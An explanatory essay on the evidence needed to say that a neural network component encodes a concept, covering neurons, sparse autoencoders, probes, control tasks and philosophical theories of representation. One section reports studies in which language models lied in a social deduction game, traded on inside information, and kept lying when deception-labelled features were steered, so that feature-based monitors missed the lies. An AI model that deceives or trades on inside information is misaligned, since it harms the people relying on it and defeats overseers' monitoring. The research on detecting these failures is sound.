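# What establishes that a neural component encodes a concept

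## Components, concepts and two kinds of claim

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by examining the network's internal parts. Many of its results take the form "this neuron encodes French" or "this direction encodes deception", but the evidence for such claims varies widely. Researchers tend to write "encodes" when they have seen only that a part is active on French text, or that the network predicts French worse without it. They also tend to write it when they can predict what the part will do on untested text and what will change if they alter it. Neuroscientists met the same ambiguity much earlier with cells "for" faces, as did geneticists with genes "for" a disease.

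### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Most networks studied in this field are language models that use a design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

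*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes the structure of a transformer language model. For every token, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate, each reading from this list and adding to it. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token and copies information across in those proportions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token separately and extracts most of the properties that the network detects in the text.

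A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple function that maps most negative values to about zero, and outputs one number, called its activation. A layer of 512 neurons outputs 512 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a combination of neurons with a fixed weight for each. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure and change, such as a neuron, head or direction. A concept is a property of inputs or situations that people can name, such as "text in French".

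### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons come close to matching a single concept, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five properties of the input into two dimensions and then recover them. When most of the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was rare, it stored extra ones as directions that partly overlapped. A large layer has room for a great many directions that are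 almost at right angles to one another. Activity along one direction then looks like faint activity along its neighbours, but this interference does little harm if the properties seldom occur together.

Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like the same arrangement in Pythia, a public family of language models. Three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

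Neurons can also take on several meanings without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for an error of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also argues for distinguishing superposition from neurons having several meanings, and cites a count by other researchers in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

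If the meaningful units are directions, someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does the search. Bricken and colleagues trained one to rewrite the 512 activations of an MLP layer, x, as a sum over 4,096 learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f is a nonnegative number that measures how active its direction is on the current token. Training on 8 billion examples penalized both mismatches between the sum and the original activations and large totals of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so only a few directions are active on each token. Interpretability researchers usually call these directions features, though Gurnee and colleagues use the word for the property of the input.

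That procedure does not reward features for being meaningful to people or important to the network. The rewriting also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Researchers dispute whether a different autoencoder would yield different and equally good features.

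There are so many features that people rarely name them by hand. Instead, a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label, such as "political leaders". Sharkey and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis, to be judged by whether it predicts the network's behaviour.

### A unit for French

Gurnee and colleagues found candidates for a French neuron by training classifiers to identify the language of passages from European Parliament proceedings using only one neuron's activity. This located neurons active almost exclusively on French. They then ablated such a neuron, which means removing its contribution, by fixing it at zero. Ablating one neuron raised prediction error on French passages by an average of 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000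 neurons.

Findings of this kind show that a component is *implicated* in a concept, meaning that it is active when the concept is present or that removing it harms behaviour that involves the concept. This is the weak claim, and researchers sometimes use it as a definition. For example, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies a method in which a neuron counts as specific to a language if its probability of being active on text in that language passes a threshold.

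The strong claim is a *predictive account*. It states how active the unit will be on any input, including inputs unlike those in the original data. It states what that activation does further along in the network. And it gives the range of inputs over which all this holds. (Philosophers ask for more before they allow the word "encodes", such as the possibility of error.)

Suppose the only known facts are that the unit is active on French and that removing it harms French. Then it might equally detect accented letters, or any Romance language, or it might support fluent output in general. All of these fit the two facts, and they part company only on further tests:

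| Account of the unit | French sentence with no accents | Italian text | English text, with the unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in French | active | inactive | predictions unharmed |
| Accented letters | inactive | active near accents | predictions unharmed |
| Any Romance language | active | active | predictions unharmed |
| Fluent output in general | active | active | predictions harmed |

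Gurnee and colleagues also collected evidence that weakens the rival accounts. The parliamentary passages were in many languages, which counts against the Romance account. Ablating the neuron had almost no effect in other contexts, which counts against general fluency. They then compared the neuron's activation on the same token inside and outside French. This is some evidence against the accent account, because the token's spelling stays fixed, but a unit that tracked accents earlier in the passage would pass the same test.

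Even so, they call it extremely difficult to prove that the neuron responds to French and nothing else. It also fires on French names in non-French text, and it could respond to something too rare to appear in any random sample. Both problems depend on what counts as French. The true account may also be narrower than the obvious one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron whose description is French connectors or conjunctions, and a researcher who tested only whole passages could easily report it as "French".

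People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and text can be converted mechanically from one to the other, which makes Serbian unusually well suited to separating letters from language. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, fed the same sentences to Google's Gemma models in both alphabets. The two versions share no tokens, yet they activated highly overlapping sets of features, and the features active on both do not just detect letters.

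Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, then tested the range of individual features. Karne chose features that had labels describing content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In a late layer of the largest model, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. They failed more often on Serbian in Cyrillic script than in Latin script (34.6% against 25.6%), although the wording was identical. Karne acknowledges that choosing features by their response to English and Russian somewhat inflates the gap with Serbian, but this cannot explain the difference between the two scripts. The labels were mostly accurate for the passages that had produced them, but did not state the range of inputs over which they held.

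### What makes a component active, and what its activity causes

An account of a component has an input side, the conditions that make it active, and an output side, the effects of its activity. Sharkey and colleagues prefer descriptions that cover both, and Bricken and colleagues add that the two should be consistent with each other. The two sides can differ more than one would expect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Someone who saw only the input side would call it a business feature, but when both sides are considered, it seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

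Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately for thousands of Gemma-2 features. For each feature, they computed the 20 output tokens that its direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on that list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of tokens on the list after a neutral prompt. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One early feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost nothing. Amplifying it strongly just made the model repeat "school". Features in the middle layers scored low on both, which may reflect the scores more than the features, since both scores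 depend on a list of output words.

The French unit's activity might raise the probability of French words directly, or it might matter only because later layers use it. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) separated these routes for a German neuron. The experimenters first ran the model with the neuron held at its average value and stored the activations. They then ran it again with the neuron intact and inserted the stored activations, to isolate the damage that passed through other components. For some three-token German sequences, the indirect damage exceeded the direct damage.

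### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions by the evidence they demand. An *association* is a statistical link in data collected without intervening. For example, the unit's activation is higher on French text than on other text. An *intervention* result describes the average effect of setting the component to a chosen value, such as a rise in error on French passages when the unit is set to zero. A *counterfactual* describes how one particular case would have gone had the component been different. For example, the model continued this sentence with "chat", but would have written "cat" had the unit been at zero.

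Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough to establish the next. A unit's activity could be associated with French output because an earlier part of the network drives both, even if the unit itself has no effect on that output. Networks are easier to study than brains here, because a researcher can rerun the same sentence with one number changed. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, the result applies to that one run, and extending it to other sentences requires a model of how the parts depend on one another.

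A successful intervention also does not reveal what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If intervening on a unit raises the model's error on French, this shows that the unit is causally relevant. But the unit could be marking the language for later layers or boosting French words itself. Telling these roles apart requires deriving a different prediction from each and testing it.

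### A feature labelled "deception"

In practice, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "deception" feature is active relies on a broad input-side claim, that the feature is active in every form of deception that matters and inactive otherwise. Suppressing the feature to keep a model honest relies on an output-side claim.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried both uses in *The Secret Agenda*. They placed 38 language models in a party game in which lying about one's secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. In a Llama model, they turned more than a hundred deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying. The same procedure did work on a feature for bananas, so it was not simply broken. The results are preliminary, with only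 2 to 30 trials per model.

The labels may be at fault, or deception may be spread over many features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect lies in a larger Gemma model, using either the raw activations or sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. The features gave no clear improvement overall, but they seemed to preserve the signal in the activations. If that holds for other models and other lies, converting activations into features keeps the information, and the weak point is matching a single feature to a single word.

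The difficulty remains even without the labels. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model the chance to trade on inside information. Feature activations, taken together and without labels, separated the runs in which it traded from those in which it refused. When they looked up the features that differed most between the two groups, the labels included "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A detector of any trade order, honest or dishonest, would have separated the groups just as well.

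## What "encodes" requires: information, use and the possibility of error

The trading features in the insider-trading experiment carried information about misconduct, but few people would say that they encode misconduct. To justify that reluctance, we need to explain what "encodes" requires beyond a statistical link.

Philosophers of mind have worked on accounts of representation since the 1980s. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned conditions that many of them accept into tests for language models. A component represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information for its task, and if the component could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory, but thinks experimenters can treat them, crudely, as necessary and sufficient.

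To state the conditions exactly, Harding splits the network in two at one layer. The layers before the split turn an input into a list of activations, h, and the layers after it turn h into an output. The property, Z, has a set of labels, such as "singular" and "plural" for the subject of a sentence.

### Information is too cheap

Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label:

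I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. To test the condition, an experimenter trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads h and gives each label a probability, and measures its average error on new inputs. The expected error (the cross-entropy) cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so h carries at least H(Z) minus the expected error in information about Z. If half of all subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, and if a probe's expected error is 0.2 bits, h carries at least 0.8 bits about number.

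Many things pass this test. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Fred Dretske called such links natural information and distinguished them from representation, in which a state has a role in a system's processing because of its content.

The eye is a harder case because it belongs to a system that does represent things. When someone looks at a cat, the signals leaving the retina carry information about what kind of object it is. A complicated enough decoder could read "cat" from them, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the average person's brain contains one. According to information theory, processing a signal cannot add to the information it carries. If information were enough for representation, the retina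 would therefore represent cats at least as well as any later visual area, and the processing in between would be pointless. Similarly, a language model's input text carries at least as much information about the subject's grammatical number as any layer computes from it.

The later stages add a *usable format*, which researchers usually take to mean that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the property. A weighted sum can recover object identity from activity late in the visual system but not from activity in the retina. This test only roughly approximates what the next stage can do. It can be too strict, because single neurons can perform more complicated operations, or too generous, because each neuron connects to only some of the others. Whether a format is usable depends on the system that reads it, much as an encrypted file is usable only to people with the key.

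### Use

Information in a usable format may still go unused. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze whose brain carries easily decoded details of the walls' texture that do not affect where the rat goes.

Harding's test for use is to lower the information about Z, leave everything else in the activations as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read Z, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins: all the successful probes that the later layers might plausibly resemble, such as linear ones no larger than they need to be. The intervention, a, must make every such probe g less certain about Z:

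H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It must also leave the answers of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If k is a probe for some other property,

D(k(h) ‖ k(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Even then, a drop in performance doesn't always show that the model was using the component's information. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "The man with the children". If it was using the component's information about number, the intervention should push the two towards 50% each. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it may score worse on the task, but it still favours the singular verb as strongly as before. Harding therefore requires the output to degrade "in an expected way".

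The second requirement, on other properties, guards against attributing an effect to number when something else caused it. The same activations may hold the structure of the sentence, including which noun goes with which verb, and an intervention that scrambled this structure could also make "is" and "are" equally likely. Because no one can check every other property, Harding suggests choosing a list of plausible rivals and comparing how much the intervention disturbs them with how much random changes of the same size do. Harding treats the full definition as an ideal that real experiments approach.

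### Why error matters

The test for misrepresentation starts from a failure. Suppose that a model trained to judge grammar rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone proposes that a component represents "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter changes h so that every suitable probe moves towards the true label, p (here "noun" with probability 1), while probes for other properties stay where they were:

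D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

If the model now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the component was misrepresenting the word. If the rating doesn't improve, the explanation fails for that component. Swapping in activations from another sentence would be simpler, but it shows only the effect of the state that sentence produces in the component, which may itself misrepresent the word.

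To encode a concept, a component must be able to misrepresent something as an instance of that concept. A unit in a photo-tagging system might be active on every face in a test collection and on nothing else. That record fits "face" and "two dark spots above a dark bar" equally well. If the unit is later active on a rock with hollows in the right places, and the system tags the rock as a person, then the later stages have treated the activation as they do for real faces. The tag makes sense only if the activation stands for a face. The test collection could not supply this evidence because the unit was never active there without a face.

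Someone who thinks encoding requires only information can redescribe the unit as a flawless detector of "faces or face-like rocks". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) poses it for neural networks, using the example of a state that is normally triggered by dogs but also by a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever triggers it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse is not an error.

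Information also fails to explain mistakes that people make. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person's internal states carry as much information about an object's position as before, but the person reaches to the wrong side.

The main answers to Fodor's problem appeal to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes them in detail. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if, in the relevant circumstances, the condition holds every time the state occurs, so indication in this sense cannot be mistaken. But a state can have the *function* of indicating a condition, because selection or learning recruited it to do so, and still fail to perform that function. For example, a fuel gauge stuck on "full" still has the function of indicating the fuel level.

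Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer, the system that acts on the signal. When a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive. The splash means danger because diving helped past beavers only when danger was there. It can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, so Millikan's theory doesn't require a strong correlation. David Papineau applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent a leopard, an eagle and a snake respectively, because those are the circumstances in which each response would help the monkeys survive.

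Nicholas Shea's account, which Harding uses to motivate the three conditions, combines correlation with function. On this account, a component represents a property when its correlation with the property helps to explain how the system performs a task, provided that selection or learning has made that performance robust. Training can provide this history for language models, as evolution does for animals. But the history is messy, because language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks they weren't trained for. Harding avoids this difficulty by stipulating the task, so a component represents a property relative to that task.

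*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to information and use but rejects the possibility of error as a condition. Harding wants correct representation to help explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to help explain its failures. The paper objects that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of error does not belong on a checklist for diagnosing representation. This is somewhat persuasive, since a model can reach the right answer despite an internal error. But without that condition, the checklist cannot rule out the interpretation that a component encodes "faces or face-like rocks".

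Harding later concedes, with Geiger and Icard, that the defence requires preferring a simpler account of a network to one that fits slightly better. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) considers a network that judges whether two objects are the same and gets one pair wrong. If we say that a component computes "same, or this particular pair", our account fits the network perfectly and contains no error. If we say that the component misrepresents the pair, we are choosing the simpler account, on which it computes "same". The paper suggests two possible grounds for this choice: the larger system may treat the response as a mistake and tend to correct it, or simpler accounts may predict better.

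### What the frog's eye detects

The standard test case for theories of content is a frog catching flies. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959, reprinted 1968), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond best when a small dark object enters their part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in lighting or a moving background do not affect the response. The researchers were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

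Frogs flick out their tongues at almost anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that the visual signal that triggers the snap means "frog food", because snapping fed past frogs only when food was there. Karen Neander holds that it means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value and evolution cannot have selected it for a sensitivity it never had. Fodor argued that function cannot settle which meaning is right. If flies and small dark moving things always coincided in the frog's habitat, detecting one was as useful as detecting the other.

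The usual reply to Fodor is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and thump at the same time, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This reply helps less with frogs. Frogs got their food by detecting small dark moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped the mechanism spread.

Millikan and Neander disagree about whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. It does if the signal represents food, as Millikan holds, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing, as Neander holds. Neander's reading still allows for error, because a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The signal therefore meets Harding's three conditions on either reading, and Harding acknowledges that the conditions do little to settle which content is right. Bergman (2024) argues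 that theories of this kind can allow some indeterminacy, and that the task is to find out how much and what sort.

### Separating concepts that occur together

The obvious experiment is to find or build inputs where one concept applies and the other does not. In most short English sentences, the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a unit that tracks one appears to track the other. In a sentence that begins "The man with the children", the subject is "man", but the noun nearest the verb is "children". Testing the trading features would require runs in which the model trades honestly and runs in which it misbehaves without trading. Experimenters have offered frogs cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms, and the frogs' hunting reportedly did not change. Baker and colleagues infer that the frogs rely only on features that cutouts and worms share, but caution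 that an unnatural stimulus might engage a different mechanism.

If no such input exists, an experimenter can intervene inside the network, changing the information about one property while holding the information about the other fixed, and see which change affects the output. If every intervention that alters one also alters the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which property the component represents.

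A third approach is to test a wider range of inputs than the original task supplied. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in being "same" or "different". If the child can also tell up from down but fails when arrows replace the faces, the internal state never stood for sameness in general. Dretske discussed a related problem using ocean bacteria, which have tiny internal magnets that guide them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up to where oxygen kills them, but one can still say that their internal magnets correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed for a time that a state stands for the more distant condition, here the lack of oxygen, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. For a network, this suggests training it on a new cue for the same concept and checking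 whether the original component comes to respond to that cue.

Some pairs of properties cannot be tested with inputs that have one property but not the other, because no such inputs can exist. For example, every figure with three straight sides has three angles. Having a heart and having a kidney are different properties, even if every animal with one has the other, because the two organs have different effects and a detector could respond to either.

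Philosophers may disagree about what a brain state represents even after a decisive experiment. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called the kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the trait for that reason alone. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk towards it. Pietroski concludes that their brain state means "red". Millikan accepts the example but maintains that the state means "fewer snorf this way". Both expect the same behaviour and disagree only about whether to call it a mistake, so an account that predicts what the kimu do could leave that question open.

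### Is it enough that someone can read it?

Researchers in different fields often mean different things by "representation". Baker and colleagues, a group from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort the meanings into three levels.

| Level | What counts as a representation | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | any internal state that depends on something in the world | a correlation | which of many correlated things is the content |
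| Usable | a state with information relevant to the system's goals, in a format it could read | a linear probe | whether the system uses it |
| Used | a state that affects behaviour or later processing | stimulation, lesions, ablation | the exact content and format |

They decline to rank the levels, because each suits some kinds of research. For example, someone who has learned a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored something that will matter once they know the language, but a strict test of current use would miss it. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. In this small, informal poll, some people thought about use but published evidence of usability, and nobody did the reverse.

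Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, argue that recoverability is enough. On their definition, activations h represent a signal s if a chosen readout procedure, π, recovers it:

s = π(h)

Under this definition, neither the cause of the activations nor their later use matters. The best argument offered for it is that content can lack a matching cause. When a sleeper dreams of a dog, no dog produced the brain activity, but a decoder trained on waking activity may still output "dog". The definition also allows for error. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the recovered signal differs from the true one.

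Their experiments also count against tying a representation to its usual cause. They added noise to the activations that a picture produced in an image-recognition network, then searched for the picture whose activations came closest to the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers of one network, the search closely recovered the original picture even at a correlation distance of 0.7, where 0 means perfectly correlated and 1 means uncorrelated. A picture therefore corresponds to a broad region of activation space, most of which ordinary inputs may never reach. Some applications only require that information can be recovered from the activations. A lie detector that reads a model's activations, for example, can work even if the model doesn't use that information when it lies.

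The definition is weak because it depends so heavily on the choice of readout. The search for a matching picture repeatedly runs the layers before the cut but never uses the layers after it, so it does not show that the network itself could use the noisy activations. The rope example is convincing because its readout is the person's own report, which their brain produces from the activity. If an outside decoder replaced that report, the retina would again count as representing cats, and a badly trained decoder would turn good activations into misrepresentations.

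## Reading a concept from activity: selective units, probes and chance baselines

Researchers can connect a component with a concept without changing the network. They can collect the inputs that activate a component most and look for what those inputs share, or they can label inputs for a concept and train a probe to predict the labels from activations. Both methods give correlational evidence, which can show at most that a component is implicated. Often it doesn't show even that, because both methods also give positive results on random directions and untrained networks. A result therefore needs a baseline, the score the same test gives when the claim is false.

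### The inputs that activate a unit most

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of text, sorts the inputs by the unit's activation and reads the top ten or twenty. If they share a property, the list shows only that the inputs in this collection that activate the unit most have that property. This isn't enough to name the unit after the property, because other inputs with the property may leave the unit inactive, and the list would not include them. The list also leaves out inputs that activate the unit moderately.

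In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can support a confident label in one dataset and a different label in another. They studied BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into activations for other programs to use. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections and recorded the 768 neurons of its last layer at a marker token that serves as a summary of the sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

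Neuron 221 was typical. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was drawn at random or contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a direction with random weights. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the random draws. So the top sentences did have something in common, but this was no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. The sample was small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random draws), but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large for the sample size to explain.

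Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space, where those with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same few clusters, so they resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

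Some directions tracked the same thing in all four collections of text. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often particular tokens occurred in each band. In each collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the associations held only for some kinds of text.

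The usual response has been to draw examples from more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller ones, and checked that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. Two sources is a low threshold, and the problem persists. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal" feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that did not carry over when the same model processed web text. Researchers now use lists of top examples mostly as a starting point for automatic descriptions, which they then score on other inputs.

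### Probes, and how much they learn by themselves

An experimenter fits a probe to the activations h from labelled inputs and measures its accuracy on new ones. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities:

P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A holds the weights, b is an offset for each label, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. High accuracy shows that such a probe can recover the labels from the activations, on inputs like those in the test. It does not show whether the network uses the information. It also does not show how much the probe learned to compute the labels itself, because a flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

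Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the probe's own contribution. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. Then they built a *control task* with the same 45 tags. Every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so that "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. No rule of grammar predicts such tags, and a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

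selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the linear probe this was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, were as accurate but less selective:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
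| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy (first column), but the largest one learned nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

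That explanation points to a flaw in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on arbitrary tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that random tags cannot be present in the activations, so that any success on them must come from the probe. Each tag depends only on the word, and the activations carry the word's identity, so the tags can be easier to learn from some activations than from others. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily words can be told apart at that layer.

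Control tasks are still in use, but high selectivity counts against only one rival explanation, that the probe memorised words. A probe can be highly selective while reading a different property that accompanies the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in presenting high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

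More careful recent studies use controls that target a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) controls for vocabulary instead. In one experiment, a probe has to score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier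 that uses only which words the text contains.

Shuffling the labels can be a weaker control than it looks. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort activations into three classes according to the state of the evidence available to the model. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and about 33%, which is chance, with shuffled ones. But if labels are shuffled example by example, nothing a probe memorises can help it on new examples, so even a probe with unlimited capacity would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang's tags avoid this problem because the same words appear again in the test. Shuffling can expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure what the probe computes for itself.

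*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same control. It used an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens to read from, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe was 88.0% accurate, against 28.2% with random labels, and the paper infers that the probe reads information out and does no separate computation. That doesn't follow, especially since a plain linear probe was only 31.9% accurate. The attention probe may have been better at finding the right tokens, but the random-label control can't show whether that explains the difference.

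### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels are unrelated to the photographs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about ten will pass by chance.

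Méloux and colleagues produced a counterpart in a language model. They gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

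The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so correcting for the number of tests makes the finding disappear. But a random network does hold information about its input. It transforms the words by a fixed rule, so a review containing "terrible" produces different activations from one without it, and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's success was therefore probably real, but it would be a mistake to credit it to something the network had learned.

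Their proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on random networks. The experimenter chooses a score, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the trained network (T) and for B copies with random weights (T₁ to T_B). The p-value, the probability of doing this well if training had made no difference, is then roughly the share of random copies that match or beat the trained network:

p = (1 + number of copies with Tᵢ ≥ T) / (B + 1)

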